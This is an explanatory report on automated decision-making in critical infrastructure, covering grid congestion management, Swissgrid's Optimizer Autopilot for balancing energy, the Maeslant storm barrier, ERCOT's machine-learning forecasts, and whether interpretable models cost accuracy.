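# Automated decisions in critical infrastructure: efficiency, transparency and reliability

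## What does it mean for infrastructure to depend on automated decisions?

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. The companies that run these systems rely on operational technology, which is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Some of this software only displays readings. Software that recommends or carries out an operating decision is an automated decision system, whether it uses fixed rules, optimisation or machine learning.

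Such systems usually improve routine operation because they can compare more options than a person can, and faster. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine-learning tools as a way to give control-room staff recommendations at critical moments that require a quick response.

Operators, the control-room staff who supervise the system, are accountable for the service along with the infrastructure company that employs them. If software makes most day-to-day decisions, operators may lose their understanding of how the service runs. They also have to step in when the software fails, and by then they may be out of practice.

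Infrastructure can depend on automated decisions to different degrees. A control room can use a forecasting program every day and still manage well enough without it. If the program fails or someone switches it off, conventional automation or a manual procedure takes over. The control room depends on the program once this fallback can no longer deliver the usual level of service.

### One decision in a grid control room

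Suppose that strong wind in the north of a country is feeding cities in the south over two identical lines. Each line can safely carry 100 megawatts. At the moment 120 megawatts flow south, 60 on each line. (Real grids have thousands of lines and the numbers here are invented, but the steps are the same.)

The control room receives meter readings of voltage and power flow, along with the positions of the breakers, the switches that connect or disconnect equipment. Some readings are slightly wrong and some never arrive, so a program called a state estimator calculates the set of voltages across the network that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. The operator is therefore already looking at a calculation before anyone proposes an action. The estimate matters because, under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a transmission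 grid is in its normal state only if, among other conditions, voltages and power flows are within set security limits.

With 60 megawatts on each line, everything is within limits. But the N-1 rule also requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single major component. Software checks this by simulating the loss of each component in turn. If one of the two lines is lost, the other has to carry 120 megawatts, 20 more than is safe.

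A grid is congested when power flows exceed, or would exceed after a fault, what a line or transformer can safely carry. Control-room staff use this physical definition. In its electricity market regulation, the European Union (2024) instead defines congestion by the trades between areas that the network cannot accommodate, and *Study electricity networks congestions definitions*, published by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, lists more than one legal definition.

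The software then repeats the test for the hours ahead. This forecast draws on expected generation and demand, maintenance schedules, planned switching and signals from the electricity market (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*). Storms and large public events add uncertainty. Operators deal with most congestion at this stage, before it occurs (*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, 2022).

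One remedy for the missing 20 megawatts is redispatch, in which the operator pays power plants to change their output. If northern plants produce 20 megawatts less and southern plants 20 more, the flow between them falls to 100 megawatts, which either line could carry alone. With hundreds of plants, choosing the changes becomes a mathematical problem called optimal power flow. The solution is the set of plant outputs with the lowest total cost that keeps supply equal to demand and every line within its limit. According to *Optimal Power Flow* (2018), German transmission companies ramp up back-up plants to the levels given by this calculation whenever the market result might endanger the grid.

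The other main remedy is a topological action, which reroutes power by switching lines or rearranging connections in a substation. It might, for example, send some of the wind power out by a third, longer route. Rerouting burns little or no extra fuel, but the number of options grows quickly. If ten circuits meet in a substation and each can connect to either of two busbars (the metal bars that join circuits), there are 512 possible arrangements. Two such substations have more than 260,000 combined arrangements, and a change at one alters the flows at the other.

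Operators have had surprisingly little automated help with this step. Mussi and colleagues describe engineers who think of a possible action from experience, test it in a simulator and try another if it fails. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision aid to enter service in a transmission company's control room.

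Research prototypes automate the step more fully. The program in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) stays idle while the grid is safe. When congestion occurs, it simulates a redispatch and a topological action and picks whichever reduces the load on the most heavily loaded line more. If neither is enough, it takes the five best topological candidates, works out a separate redispatch for each, and issues one of the combinations. The company can also set a parameter that favours one kind of remedy, for example so that the program switches lines only when the benefit over redispatch is substantial. That setting is a policy about money and risk, but an operator who sees only the resulting proposal can't tell whether it determined the choice.

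An operator must approve an action by what Mussi and colleagues call the last time to decide, which is the moment the action must take effect minus the time it needs. Suppose one of the two lines has failed and the other is overheating and will disconnect automatically at 15:00. If a power plant needs 20 minutes to change its output, the operator must order redispatch by 14:40. Switching that takes five minutes can wait until 14:55. If a proposal reaches the screen at 14:50, it is too late for redispatch, and the operator has five minutes to check the switching option.

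Then the breakers move, new readings come in and the cycle starts again. Switching also has risks, and the EU's version of the N-1 rule allows for them. The *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* reproduces the rule, under which a company need not comply during a switching sequence or while it prepares a remedy. After a fault, the company must return the grid to a normal state as soon as possible, and the grid without the lost component becomes the baseline for the next test.

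### Efficiency, reliability and resilience

Efficiency is the service a system delivers for a given cost, time, staff effort or equipment capacity, and it matters which of these is meant. Reliability is how well the infrastructure meets its operating requirements, such as uninterrupted supply. Resilience is how well the system and its staff recover after service fails. A grid that loses power once in thirty years and takes two weeks to restart is reliable but not very resilient.

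The two lines show how efficiency and reliability can conflict. Together they could carry 200 megawatts, but the N-1 rule limits them to 100, so half of their capacity is held in reserve for a fault that rarely happens. Lines can tolerate a modest overload for a short time. If software could find and make the necessary corrections within minutes of a fault, the company might send 120 megawatts south all day and adjust the flows only when a line failed. It would then deliver a fifth more power with the same equipment. But reliability would depend on software that had previously been only a convenience. The software would have to work in those few minutes, and an operator would have to cut the flow back to 100 megawatts before switching it off.

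### How much authority the software has

Software has the least authority in decision support, where it proposes or evaluates actions but a person decides what to do and acts through the ordinary controls. GridOptions is one example. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as presenting evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a more conventional tool would recommend one for the person to accept or reject.

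Software with more authority carries out an action once a person approves it. In the demonstration that accompanies the AlphaZero paper, a program monitors the grid and suggests topological actions and their likely results. The operator confirms one, and the system applies it. Air traffic researchers envision a similar arrangement, which Mussi and colleagues call "management by consent", for dividing airspace among controllers.

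Finally, software can act alone. *The Concept of the Deep Learning-Based System "Artificial Dispatcher"* (2018) describes this mode for an entire grid, with preventive and emergency actions taking effect without operator verification. It also describes a milder "dispatcher advisor" mode. Automatic devices have long had full authority over narrow tasks. A protective relay, which opens a breaker when a reading crosses a set limit, has to act alone because no person could react in time.

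These degrees describe who formally holds the decision, which can differ from who makes it in practice. The operator with five minutes left at 14:50 may press "confirm" on a proposal that nobody has examined. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking and even against contrary evidence, makes that more likely. The opposite error is to ignore a tool that is usually right. Calibrated trust lies between the two and means relying on a system to the degree that it is dependable in the situation at hand. Mussi and colleagues concede that it remains an open question how far human oversight is feasible in systems that would have a person formally in charge.

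### Any technique can be opaque

Automated decision techniques differ, but any of them can be opaque to a user, not just the recent AI that people tend to associate with opacity.

The simplest automated decisions follow a fixed rule, such as opening a breaker when the current exceeds a set value for a set time. Anyone can understand one such rule, but a grid contains a great many, which different engineers set in different decades. An operator who watches three lines disconnect in ten seconds may not know which rules fired or in what order. Optimisation methods, such as optimal power flow, search for the best answer under stated conditions. The mathematics is public, but the answer may depend on hundreds of conditions at once. Knowing that it was the cheapest solution does not help someone who suspects that one of the inputs is wrong.

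Machine learning replaces hand-written instructions with patterns that an algorithm extracts from data. Because nobody wrote those patterns, even the developers may struggle to explain why a given input led to a given output. Large language models are machine-learning models that generate text in reply to a prompt. Engineers usually build some randomness into them (CISA, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, 2025), so the same prompt can produce different answers. When asked to justify a proposal, a language model will give a fluent reason that may be false. Agents are programs that use such models to initiate actions on their own, often over several steps, so an error can go unnoticed at more points.

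These techniques have spread unevenly. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed reports on American energy, water and finance. They found that these sectors have long used predictive machine learning, but the reports contained no explicit example of generative AI (the family that includes language models) in operational technology.

An automated system's complexity does not determine how much authority it has. A simple relay can act without human approval, while a complex language model may only summarise alarms for operators. Opacity also depends on the observer, so an optimiser's output may be obvious to the engineer who built it but not to the operator on the night shift.

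### Who needs to see what

Transparency is how far people can see what an automated system is doing, how it works and what its limits are. Explainability is narrower and concerns how far a user can understand the reasons for a particular output. Writers use the terms differently, however. For CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, transparency concerns how the system works as a whole, while Mussi and colleagues use it to mean a display of the process's current state, as opposed to a later explanation of why the system acted. A vendor could truthfully claim "transparency" in one sense and offer none in the other, so it helps to ask what a person can see.

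| What a person can see | Example from the two-line grid | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Current status | Is the program running, how old are its readings, and has it already switched anything? | Operators, minute by minute |
| Reasons for one output | Why open this breaker when redispatch was available? | Operators before they approve; engineers who look into an odd proposal |
| The system as a whole | Which data, rules and preferences shaped it, and in what conditions does it go wrong? | Engineers, the managers who decide whether to use it, regulators |
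| A record for audit | What did the program receive and propose at 14:50, and who approved it? | Accident investigators, regulators and, through them, the public |

None of these can replace the others. A complete log is useless to an operator who has five minutes to decide. A good explanation of today's proposal doesn't reveal that the program has never handled an ice storm. An operator may know very well how the system usually behaves and still not notice that its data feed froze ten minutes ago.

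Operators need to set up logging before an audit, because nobody can reconstruct what the software never stored. CISA recommends logging inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI system an identity in the log distinct from that of any human user. Without a separate identity, an investigator could not tell whether a person or a program had opened a circuit breaker.

The public needs the least technical explanation. People who lost power want to know why, who was responsible and whether it will happen again, and few of them would gain much from a list of breaker positions. CISA warns that network diagrams and system configurations are highly valuable to attackers, so an infrastructure company may owe a regulator information that it should not publish. The public then has to rely on the regulator to understand that information.

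## Which operating decisions are already automated, and what is gained?

A power grid needs constant small corrections to keep generation and consumption in balance. Software has long made many of these corrections automatically, because operators could not order each one by hand. More recently, companies have begun to automate decisions that operators used to make. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, did this in 2025 and has published enough detail for readers to follow the change step by step.

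### Balancing the Swiss grid

Generation has to match consumption at every moment to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. Producers and suppliers plan their schedules in advance, but the schedules turn out wrong when clouds arrive early or a power plant fails. Swissgrid makes up the difference with control energy, also called balancing energy. It pays power plants, storage systems and large consumers to raise or lower their output or consumption. Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030* describes three reserves, which act at different speeds.

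| Reserve | What activates it | Time to full power |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The plant's own measurement of the frequency | 30 seconds |
| Secondary | An automatic signal that Swissgrid sends every second | 5 minutes |
| Tertiary | An order from Swissgrid, which operators used to give by hand | 10 minutes, after at least 2.5 minutes' notice |

Nobody has to approve the use of primary or secondary reserves, but operators decided when to call on the tertiary reserve and how much energy to order. They could wait until an imbalance had lasted a while, or order in advance if they saw one coming. Ordering in advance can save money because tertiary energy is generally cheaper than secondary energy. It also leaves the secondary reserve free for critical situations, according to Swissgrid's project web page, *Optimizer Autopilot*.

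Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecast shows Switzerland 80 megawatts short for a quarter of an hour, or 20 megawatt-hours. Tertiary energy costs €150 per megawatt-hour and secondary energy €250. Ordering tertiary energy in advance costs €3,000, while leaving the shortfall to the secondary reserve costs €5,000. But if the shortfall never appears, Swissgrid has spent €3,000 on energy that the secondary reserve has to cancel out. Even if cancelling it out costs nothing, ordering in advance saves money on average only if the chance of the shortfall is above 60%, so a good decision depends mostly on an accurate forecast.

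The forecast also has to come early because a tertiary plant takes about twelve and a half minutes after the order to reach full power, including the notice period. Errors in solar forecasts suit this kind of advance planning because, as Swissgrid notes, they tend to stay in the same direction for longer periods. Demand for balancing energy has risen continuously over the last six years, mainly because of solar power.

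Operators had all the data they needed but hardly any time to analyse it during a busy shift. Swissgrid argues that the problem is also too complex for anyone to analyse in real time, so operators could not guarantee the cheapest choice every time. This is plausible, but the company gives no figure for how much the operators' choices cost.

The Optimizer Autopilot, the company's in-house system, forecasts the near-term imbalance and market prices, calculates how much tertiary energy to activate, and selects the cheapest offers.

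### How the Autopilot gained authority

The project began with several master's theses, according to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* on Swissgrid's blog. Swissgrid then built an internal data platform, and a team from its technology, market and operations departments turned the idea into a prototype. The control room staff, who had been activating control energy for decades, were sceptical and asked, "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?"

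At this stage the software only provided decision support, and operators hardly used it. One reason was that using it took a lot of time, and they were already too busy to analyse data. After some frank discussions, Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help, and usage rose. The teams then agreed at a joint meeting to try the tool properly, with management's attention and a shared goal of using it as much as possible. They brought the fully automated version into operation between January and May 2025. Swissgrid dates the decision-support version to May 2024 and the autopilot mode to April 2025.

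Steiner describes no trial that compared the software's choices with the operators' own. The teams tracked how often people used the tool, which is a weak test of whether they should have used it. A usage rate counts a proposal that an operator checked carefully the same as one that a tired operator accepted without checking, so it can't distinguish calibrated trust from automation bias.

The blog post also describes the activation of control energy as completely automatic. In its annual results, however, Swissgrid (2026) states that the system activates the best product automatically "up to a certain threshold". Presumably an operator decides above it. Swissgrid does not give the threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether the software handles nearly every activation or only the small ones.

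Operators still watch the overall state of the grid and regularly check and categorise the software's results. They also have a safety margin that many control rooms lack, because the secondary reserve automatically starts to correct the error if the Autopilot orders too much or too little tertiary energy. A single bad forecast therefore costs money well before it threatens supply. A forecast that stayed wrong for hours would be more serious, because it would use up the secondary reserve that the company wants to keep free.

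### What the Autopilot saved

Swissgrid estimates that the software saved around €20 million in control energy costs in 2025, an average of about €570 for each of the year's roughly 35,000 quarter-hours. The gain came from making slightly better choices thousands of times. Swissgrid spent 177.3 million francs on control energy that year (a franc was worth slightly more than a euro), so the software would have cut the bill by roughly a tenth.

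Swissgrid does not state what baseline it used to calculate savings. In *Swissgrid is ready for the energy future*, part of the annual report, the company's chairman and chief executive, Bult and Zumwald, make the less specific claim that the Autopilot has already saved tens of millions of francs.

Procurement costs, excluding some special items, fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025. Swissgrid attributes this mainly to better procurement processes and the Autopilot, but the drop is more than ten times the saving it claims for the Autopilot, so most of it must have other causes. One is that 2024 was an unusually bad year. Large imbalances often used up every available offer of secondary energy, mostly on summer days. This happened much less in 2025, which Swissgrid attributes partly to better solar forecasts that it had worked on with the industry.

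Swissgrid could use a fairer baseline by replaying every quarter-hour of 2025 with the rules of thumb that operators followed before, or by returning the decision to operators on randomly chosen days and comparing the bills. The €20 million figure may well come from the first method. Until Swissgrid publishes its method, it is best to treat the figure as the company's own estimate, which is believable in size but which nobody outside can check.

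Swissgrid also says the software has freed operators for other tasks and made secondary energy more available, but gives no figures for either effect. The grid was available 100% of the time in 2025, so the handover did no obvious harm in its first months. However, the grid rarely fails and would probably have had a good year anyway.

### A storm barrier that closes without approval

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam from the North Sea. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres wide, can close the waterway between the sea and the port, but they stay open almost all the time so that ships can pass. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that manages the barrier, gives the decision rule on its page *Maeslant Barrier*. The barrier closes if the predicted water level exceeds 3.0 metres near Rotterdam or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht, another city it protects. (Zero is roughly the average level of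 the North Sea.) No person has to approve the closure, but when flooding is likely, a team monitors the process and can intervene by hand.

The rule uses a predicted level because the gates need up to two hours to fill with water and sink to the bottom. If the software started closing them only when the water reached three metres, they would close too late. Like the Autopilot, the barrier therefore depends on an accurate forecast.

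Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans describe the software, called BOS after the Dutch for "decision and support system". Despite its name, BOS controls the barrier rather than just advising the people who watch it.

The main reason to automate the closing of the Maeslant barrier is to avoid relying on someone's judgement in a rare emergency, and cost has little to do with it. Swiss operators balanced the grid every day and could learn from their mistakes, but storms that require closing the barrier are too rare to give anyone much practice. When one comes, the person in charge might be deciding at night, on an uncertain forecast, with heavy losses possible either way. About 300 ships pass the barrier each day, and closing it costs the port €10 million a day, according to Dutch News' *Rotterdam’s massive storm surge barrier passes its annual test* (2023). Someone who had once closed the port for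 a storm that then weakened might hesitate the next time. With a fixed rule, people can agree on the threshold in advance, when they are calm and have time to debate it.

But then the software has to work at the first attempt, in extreme weather, after years of doing almost nothing. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2022) stress this combination in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods to the design*. They report that the developers used two formal methods, Z and Spin, in the 1990s to make the system more reliable. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what software must do and checking whether it does it. Z is a notation for writing precise specifications, and Spin is a model checker.

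Model checking starts with a formal model of the design, which sets out the states the system can be in and the steps between them. Engineers also write a requirement, such as "if the predicted level exceeds the limit, the gates will close", in a formal language. A program then works through the possible sequences of events and either confirms that the model meets the requirement or produces a counterexample, a specific sequence that breaks it. The counterexample might be a coincidence that ordinary testing could miss for decades, such as a pump restarting just as a message arrives, which leaves two parts of the software waiting for each other forever.

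Model checking has a good record elsewhere. Interreg North Sea (2026), a European cooperation programme, reports that the technique exposed subtle bugs in DynamoDB, an Amazon cloud database, and a fault that made the control software of a detector at CERN unresponsive. It also lists a later use of model checking to verify a major control system of the Maeslant barrier.

A successful check proves that the model meets the written requirement, but it does not cover a bad weather forecast, a jammed gate or a closing level that somebody set too high. No one seems to know how much reliability the formal methods added in the 1990s. Chaudron and colleagues evaluated their use on the project but did not try to measure that gain.

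### One closure in 26 years

*Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the official report on the surge, confirms that the barrier closed automatically at its normal level on 21 December 2023, during Storm Pia, for the first time since its completion in 1997. Apart from scheduled tests, it had closed only in 2007 and 2018, and Dutch News reports that the trigger was deliberately lowered to 2.65 metres.

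Pia was a borderline case for a rule based on forecasts. Predictions in the days before varied so widely that forecasters struggled to give a clear water level. At 10:00 on 21 December they predicted 3.00 metres for Rotterdam, right at the limit. That evening the sea reached 3.13 metres at Hoek van Holland, near the barrier, but the water in Rotterdam, behind the closed gates, peaked at 2.44 metres.

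The forecasters assume that the barrier stays open, so the difference between the forecast 3.00 metres and the measured 2.44 metres gives a rough estimate of how much the closure lowered the water. Their forecasts for other stations were up to 58 centimetres too high during the storm, but the one for Hoek van Holland was only 3 centimetres too low. Without the closure, the water at Rotterdam would therefore probably have reached close to three metres, and the barrier probably accounts for most of the 56-centimetre difference. Zijderveld and colleagues conclude that the closure spared the area serious disruption. Most of them work for Rijkswaterstaat, so here too the operator assessed its own system, but they published the levels and the baseline that others need to check the claim.

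One success is very weak evidence of reliability. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 attempts requires about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. At one closure every 26 years, this would take nearly 8,000 years. The annual test helps assess the gates and pumps, but Rijkswaterstaat schedules it months ahead so the port can plan for it, and it cannot reproduce a storm.

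Rijkswaterstaat therefore has to calculate the reliability that it can't observe. It uses a model to estimate the risk that the barrier fails to close, and decides from the results which parts to test, repair or replace. Such a model can leave out relevant factors. *Storm Surge Clusters, Multi-Peaked Storms and Their Effect on the Performance* (2024), a preprint on the Maeslant barrier, points out that the Dutch usually assess flood defences from the statistics of extreme water levels and waves. For a movable barrier, it may matter just as much whether storms come in quick succession, because unlike a dyke, it has to reopen after one storm and be ready to close again for the next.

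### Forecasts in Texas

ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity demand in Texas with around 1,250 generating units, uses machine learning more modestly. It has built two tools to forecast quantities that older methods predict poorly. One forecasts how much energy the state's batteries hold, individually and in total. The other forecasts the demand of large flexible loads, big consumers that can change their consumption at short notice.

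Both tools update every hour. They forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. ERCOT averages the forecasts of seven machine-learning models and runs a separate deep-learning model for some kinds of extreme weather. Averaging limits the effect of any one model's quirks but makes the forecast harder to trace. Staff can read the forecasts in a web tool that they use to spot and analyse market problems, and they decide whether and how to respond.

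A third tool, still under development in August 2025, looks for errors in the real-time electricity prices calculated by ERCOT's dispatch program. That program, a conventional optimiser, already makes the important decisions by calculating how much each plant should produce and the prices that follow. Most wrong prices come from wrong input data. ERCOT has been searching for these errors with fixed rules, which is slow and misses some problems, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months. The new tool combines statistical tests with machine learning to find the faulty input. ERCOT describes the early results as quicker and more efficient but gives no figure for the improvement.

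ERCOT's white paper opens by promoting recommendations for operators during emergencies, but later lists them as a potential application. It also lists a faster way to run the optimal power flow calculation that accounts for possible faults. This calculation is currently so slow that ERCOT has to limit how many cases it studies in real time. Machine learning might allow it to study more, which could improve reliability. The white paper rates the benefits of most such ideas in words, not numbers, and calls the ratings preliminary.

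The obstacles to adopting machine learning at ERCOT are mostly mundane. Much of the company's data is incomplete, inconsistent or scattered across departments. It has traditionally hired people who know power systems, and few of them can build machine-learning tools. Security standards restrict its use of cloud computing. ERCOT also attributes the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of interpreting and explaining what the models do.

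### How common is this?

Other grid companies report similar caution. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes trials at PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States. It reports enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight" and lists five needs that a company must meet before it can deploy the technology and keep it running. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), by Jochen Cremer, Antoine Marot of the French grid company RTE, and others, draws on a survey of 110 experts about where machine learning could improve the tools for running grids. It calls on grid companies to change how they do research and development so that they can move faster without lowering their standards of testing and safety. The survey covered possible uses, so it does not give a rate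 of adoption.

Andrew Bordine, who works on grid automation at Actalent, cites an October 2025 survey in the trade magazine POWER. It covered more than 160 executives from utilities, oil and gas, and renewables. 96% of them called AI a strategic focus for their companies, but 42% were still exploring AI or in the early stages of introducing it.

Neither number measures how many operating decisions software makes. Executives can call something a strategic focus before they have bought it, and the sample includes oil and gas companies that run no power grid. Bordine does not name the organisation behind the survey. The remaining 58% may be further along, but possibly with very different tools. His examples of what utilities are testing are cameras that spot cracked poles, checks on manually entered data, and chatbots that tell customers when their power will return. All of these could save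 staff time, but none makes decisions about how the grid runs.

A useful survey would ask about particular decisions. Balancing in Switzerland is automatic up to a limit, while people still choose topological actions, even where a tool like GridOptions helps them. In some data centres, software directly controls the cooling. A company could have all of these arrangements and count as a single "yes" in a survey that asked only whether it used AI. Bordine advises utilities to have a person make the final decision every time, which would rule out the Autopilot.

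## Does greater efficiency require less transparency?

The Autopilot can act on small price differences every quarter-hour because no operator has to approve each order. Examples like this make it seem that infrastructure companies must give up transparency to gain efficiency. People who claim this may mean that opaque models are more accurate, that explaining and reviewing decisions takes time, that simple rules leave equipment underused, or that interpretable systems cost more to build. Any of these could be true even if the others are false.

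### Are opaque models more accurate?

An interpretable model has a form that people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules or a sum of a few separate effects. A black box is either secret or too complicated to follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) called it a myth that a model must be less interpretable to be more accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, which are tables of meaningful measurements such as the age of a cable or the outdoor temperature. She argued that simple methods often predict about as well on such data as deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of adjustable calculations.

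Part of Rudin's evidence comes from a project to predict power grid failures in New York City. The data were very messy and included free-text repair tickets, manhole inspections and accounting records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpretability improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did, because the team could interpret its results, find errors and false assumptions in the data, and process the data again. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models, which use only a few inputs.

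Rudin's explanation is that limited data is rarely enough to identify one best model. Suppose a company has records of 500 cable failures. One model might use age and load and another the manufacturer and the weather, and both could predict next year's failures almost equally well because the oldest cables came from the same few manufacturers. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film that gives four views of one murder. The Rashomon set consists of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. If it is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand.

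*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric version of the argument. Each possible model is a point, and models that make similar predictions are close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, then any ball of radius δ that lies entirely within the region of good models contains a good simple model, because some simple model lies within δ of the ball's centre. If ten such balls fit into the region without overlapping, there are at least ten good simple models. Noise in the outcomes tends to enlarge the region, because no model can predict chance.

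They illustrate this with data on loan defaults. Seven methods predicted between 69.7% and 73.8% of cases correctly, and the most accurate was an interpretable model that adds up risk scores. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, about the same as a decision tree with only seven end points. Results varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the exact ranking means little. Credit analysts had noticed something similar long before. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, who found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on the test sample.

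The argument implies that a good simple model probably exists, but a company still has to find it. The argument is weaker when outcomes contain little noise or the inputs are raw images or sound. Rudin accepts that some applications may need a complete black box, although she had not come across one in her work on energy, medicine, criminal justice and finance.

Forecasts of electricity demand fit her conditions well. Interpretable forecasts are also useful to operators, who adjust them by hand when they have information the model does not use. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that adds up separate effects for trend, season, holidays, recent demand and temperature. An operator who distrusts the temperature forecast can see how much it contributed to the demand forecast.

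They tested the model on nine months of data from 37 utilities in the territory of MISO, which runs a grid across 15 American states. Its average error was 4.21%, compared with 5.53% for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and 9.46% for repeating the demand of two days earlier. However, when they scaled the errors against that simple baseline, the model barely beat XGBoost (0.58 against 0.59). The safest conclusion is that interpretability did not reduce accuracy here. The test included no deep-learning competitor, and the model itself uses neural networks for recent demand and temperature. An operator can see how much temperature added to the forecast, but not easily how the network arrived at that amount.

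### Neural networks that imitate the optimiser

Rudin's argument from noise does not apply to optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest safe outputs for power plants. For given demands, costs and limits, there is a lowest cost, and the conventional optimiser's solution is the standard against which accuracy is measured. The reason to replace the optimiser with a neural network is speed.

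The full problem, AC optimal power flow, includes voltages, and its equations are nonlinear and hard to solve. Companies often use a linear approximation called DC optimal power flow. (Despite the names, both describe ordinary alternating-current grids.) According to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a report from Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, just calculating the flows on a network of Britain's size takes 18 times as long with the AC equations as with the DC ones. The DC result is typically within 1–2% of the AC result, but the error can reach about 25%.

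To train a neural network for this task, engineers solve thousands of examples the slow way and adjust the network until its outputs resemble the solutions. The network can then produce a new answer in one quick pass of arithmetic. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) compared two designs in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. One predicts generator settings and then runs a conventional power flow calculation to find the voltages and line flows. The other skips that step and predicts all the voltages directly. They trained both on 40,000 demand scenarios for each of four standard test grids and tested them on 5,000 others.

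| Test grid (connection points) | Generator settings: cost accuracy | Speed-up | Direct voltages: cost accuracy | Speed-up | Direct voltages: match to each location's demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97.3% | 40× | 97.2% | 6,780× | 98.7% |
| 118 | 96.9% | 51× | 99.9% | 10,754× | 98.5% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 130× | 97.8% | 40,347× | 95.4% |
| 793 | 98.9% | 140× | 97.4% | 60,397× | 89.5% |

The conventional calculation makes the first design far slower than the second, but whether this matters depends on the use. Suppose the ordinary optimiser takes ten seconds (an invented figure). On the largest grid, the first design would then need 0.07 seconds and the second less than 0.0002, a difference that an operator with five minutes to decide would not notice. For a study of 100,000 scenarios, however, the first design would take about two hours and the second 17 seconds. The slower design matches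 supply to demand at every location, while the faster one missed the demand at individual locations by about a tenth on average. Even the slower design can overload lines, but the power flow calculation reveals the overload.

Good averages can hide rare failures. Giraud and colleagues therefore used verification software, which calculates a bound on how badly a network could break a limit for any demand in a given range, including cases that nobody tested. On the largest grid, the direct design exceeded a voltage limit by at most 1% of normal voltage in the tests. The software's bound was 5,300%, which is too high to be useful, though the true worst case is probably much milder because the bound is very loose. When the researchers penalised large worst-case bounds during training, the bound fell to 35%, which they concede may still be too high for widespread use. Training also took 28 hours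 instead of 20, and the match to each location's demand fell from 89.5% to 84.9%.

Those scenarios covered demand between 60% and 100% of its nominal level. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) put 13 learning methods through the same trials, which also included heavily loaded and congested grids, where operators most need help. The top-ranked method for the AC problem, a plain neural network, normally had an error of 0.3% in its generator outputs on a 118-bus grid, but this rose to 87% under heavy load and congestion. Methods that still kept the grid within its limits did so largely because a separate step corrected their predictions, which took extra computing time.

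Greater complexity did not reliably improve results either. Linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results, remained competitive overall. On a 300-bus grid, the cost of its DC solutions differed from the optimum by only 0.003%, but those solutions broke network limits. A larger neural network took nearly five times the computing effort of a smaller one and was less accurate. Liu and colleagues used common settings and did not tune every method as far as possible, so a specialist might get better results from a particular neural network.

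The mathematics of the DC problem suggests why a simple method can do well and then fail. As long as the same lines and plants are at their limits, the best plant outputs change roughly linearly with demand. When another line reaches its limit, that relationship changes abruptly. A model trained on few such cases has little basis for predicting the new relationship.

Engineers can also use a neural network for only part of the calculation. In *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026), a small network replaces the difficult equations of a local grid, but a conventional optimiser still finds the solution. In the case study, this cut computing time substantially and gave near-optimal results. The paper describes the approach as keeping the transparency of optimisation, which is partly true. An engineer can still read the objective and the explicit limits,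 but the learned part is as hard to interpret as any other neural network.

### Do simple rules leave savings unused?

Operators who plan topological actions by hand usually consider one pre-identified action at a time, or occasionally two. NESO estimates that considering two or three could save a further 1–3% of balancing costs, which it puts at £75 million a year. Those costs were £2,506 million in 2023/24, so £75 million is the top of the range and the bottom is about £25 million. Some university studies suggest cuts of up to 50% in the cost of congestion and other grid constraints, but their methods need long simulations and more simultaneous switching than a control room could carry out.

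Having so many possible actions is a serious difficulty for Rudin's position. No short list of rules is likely to pick the best of 260,000 arrangements, so it seems sensible to let a program learn which ones are worth trying. The program in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* learned this by trial and error in a simulator. In earlier tests on a competition grid from 2022, it had a survival rate of 82%, compared with 75% for redispatch alone, and cut redispatch costs by 60%.

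But the rival program could not switch lines. The comparison shows that switching is valuable, but not whether a more transparent program could have found equally good actions. An engineer can also repeat the program's simulations, which use ordinary power flow equations, to see what an action would do, even if nobody can say why the program proposed it.

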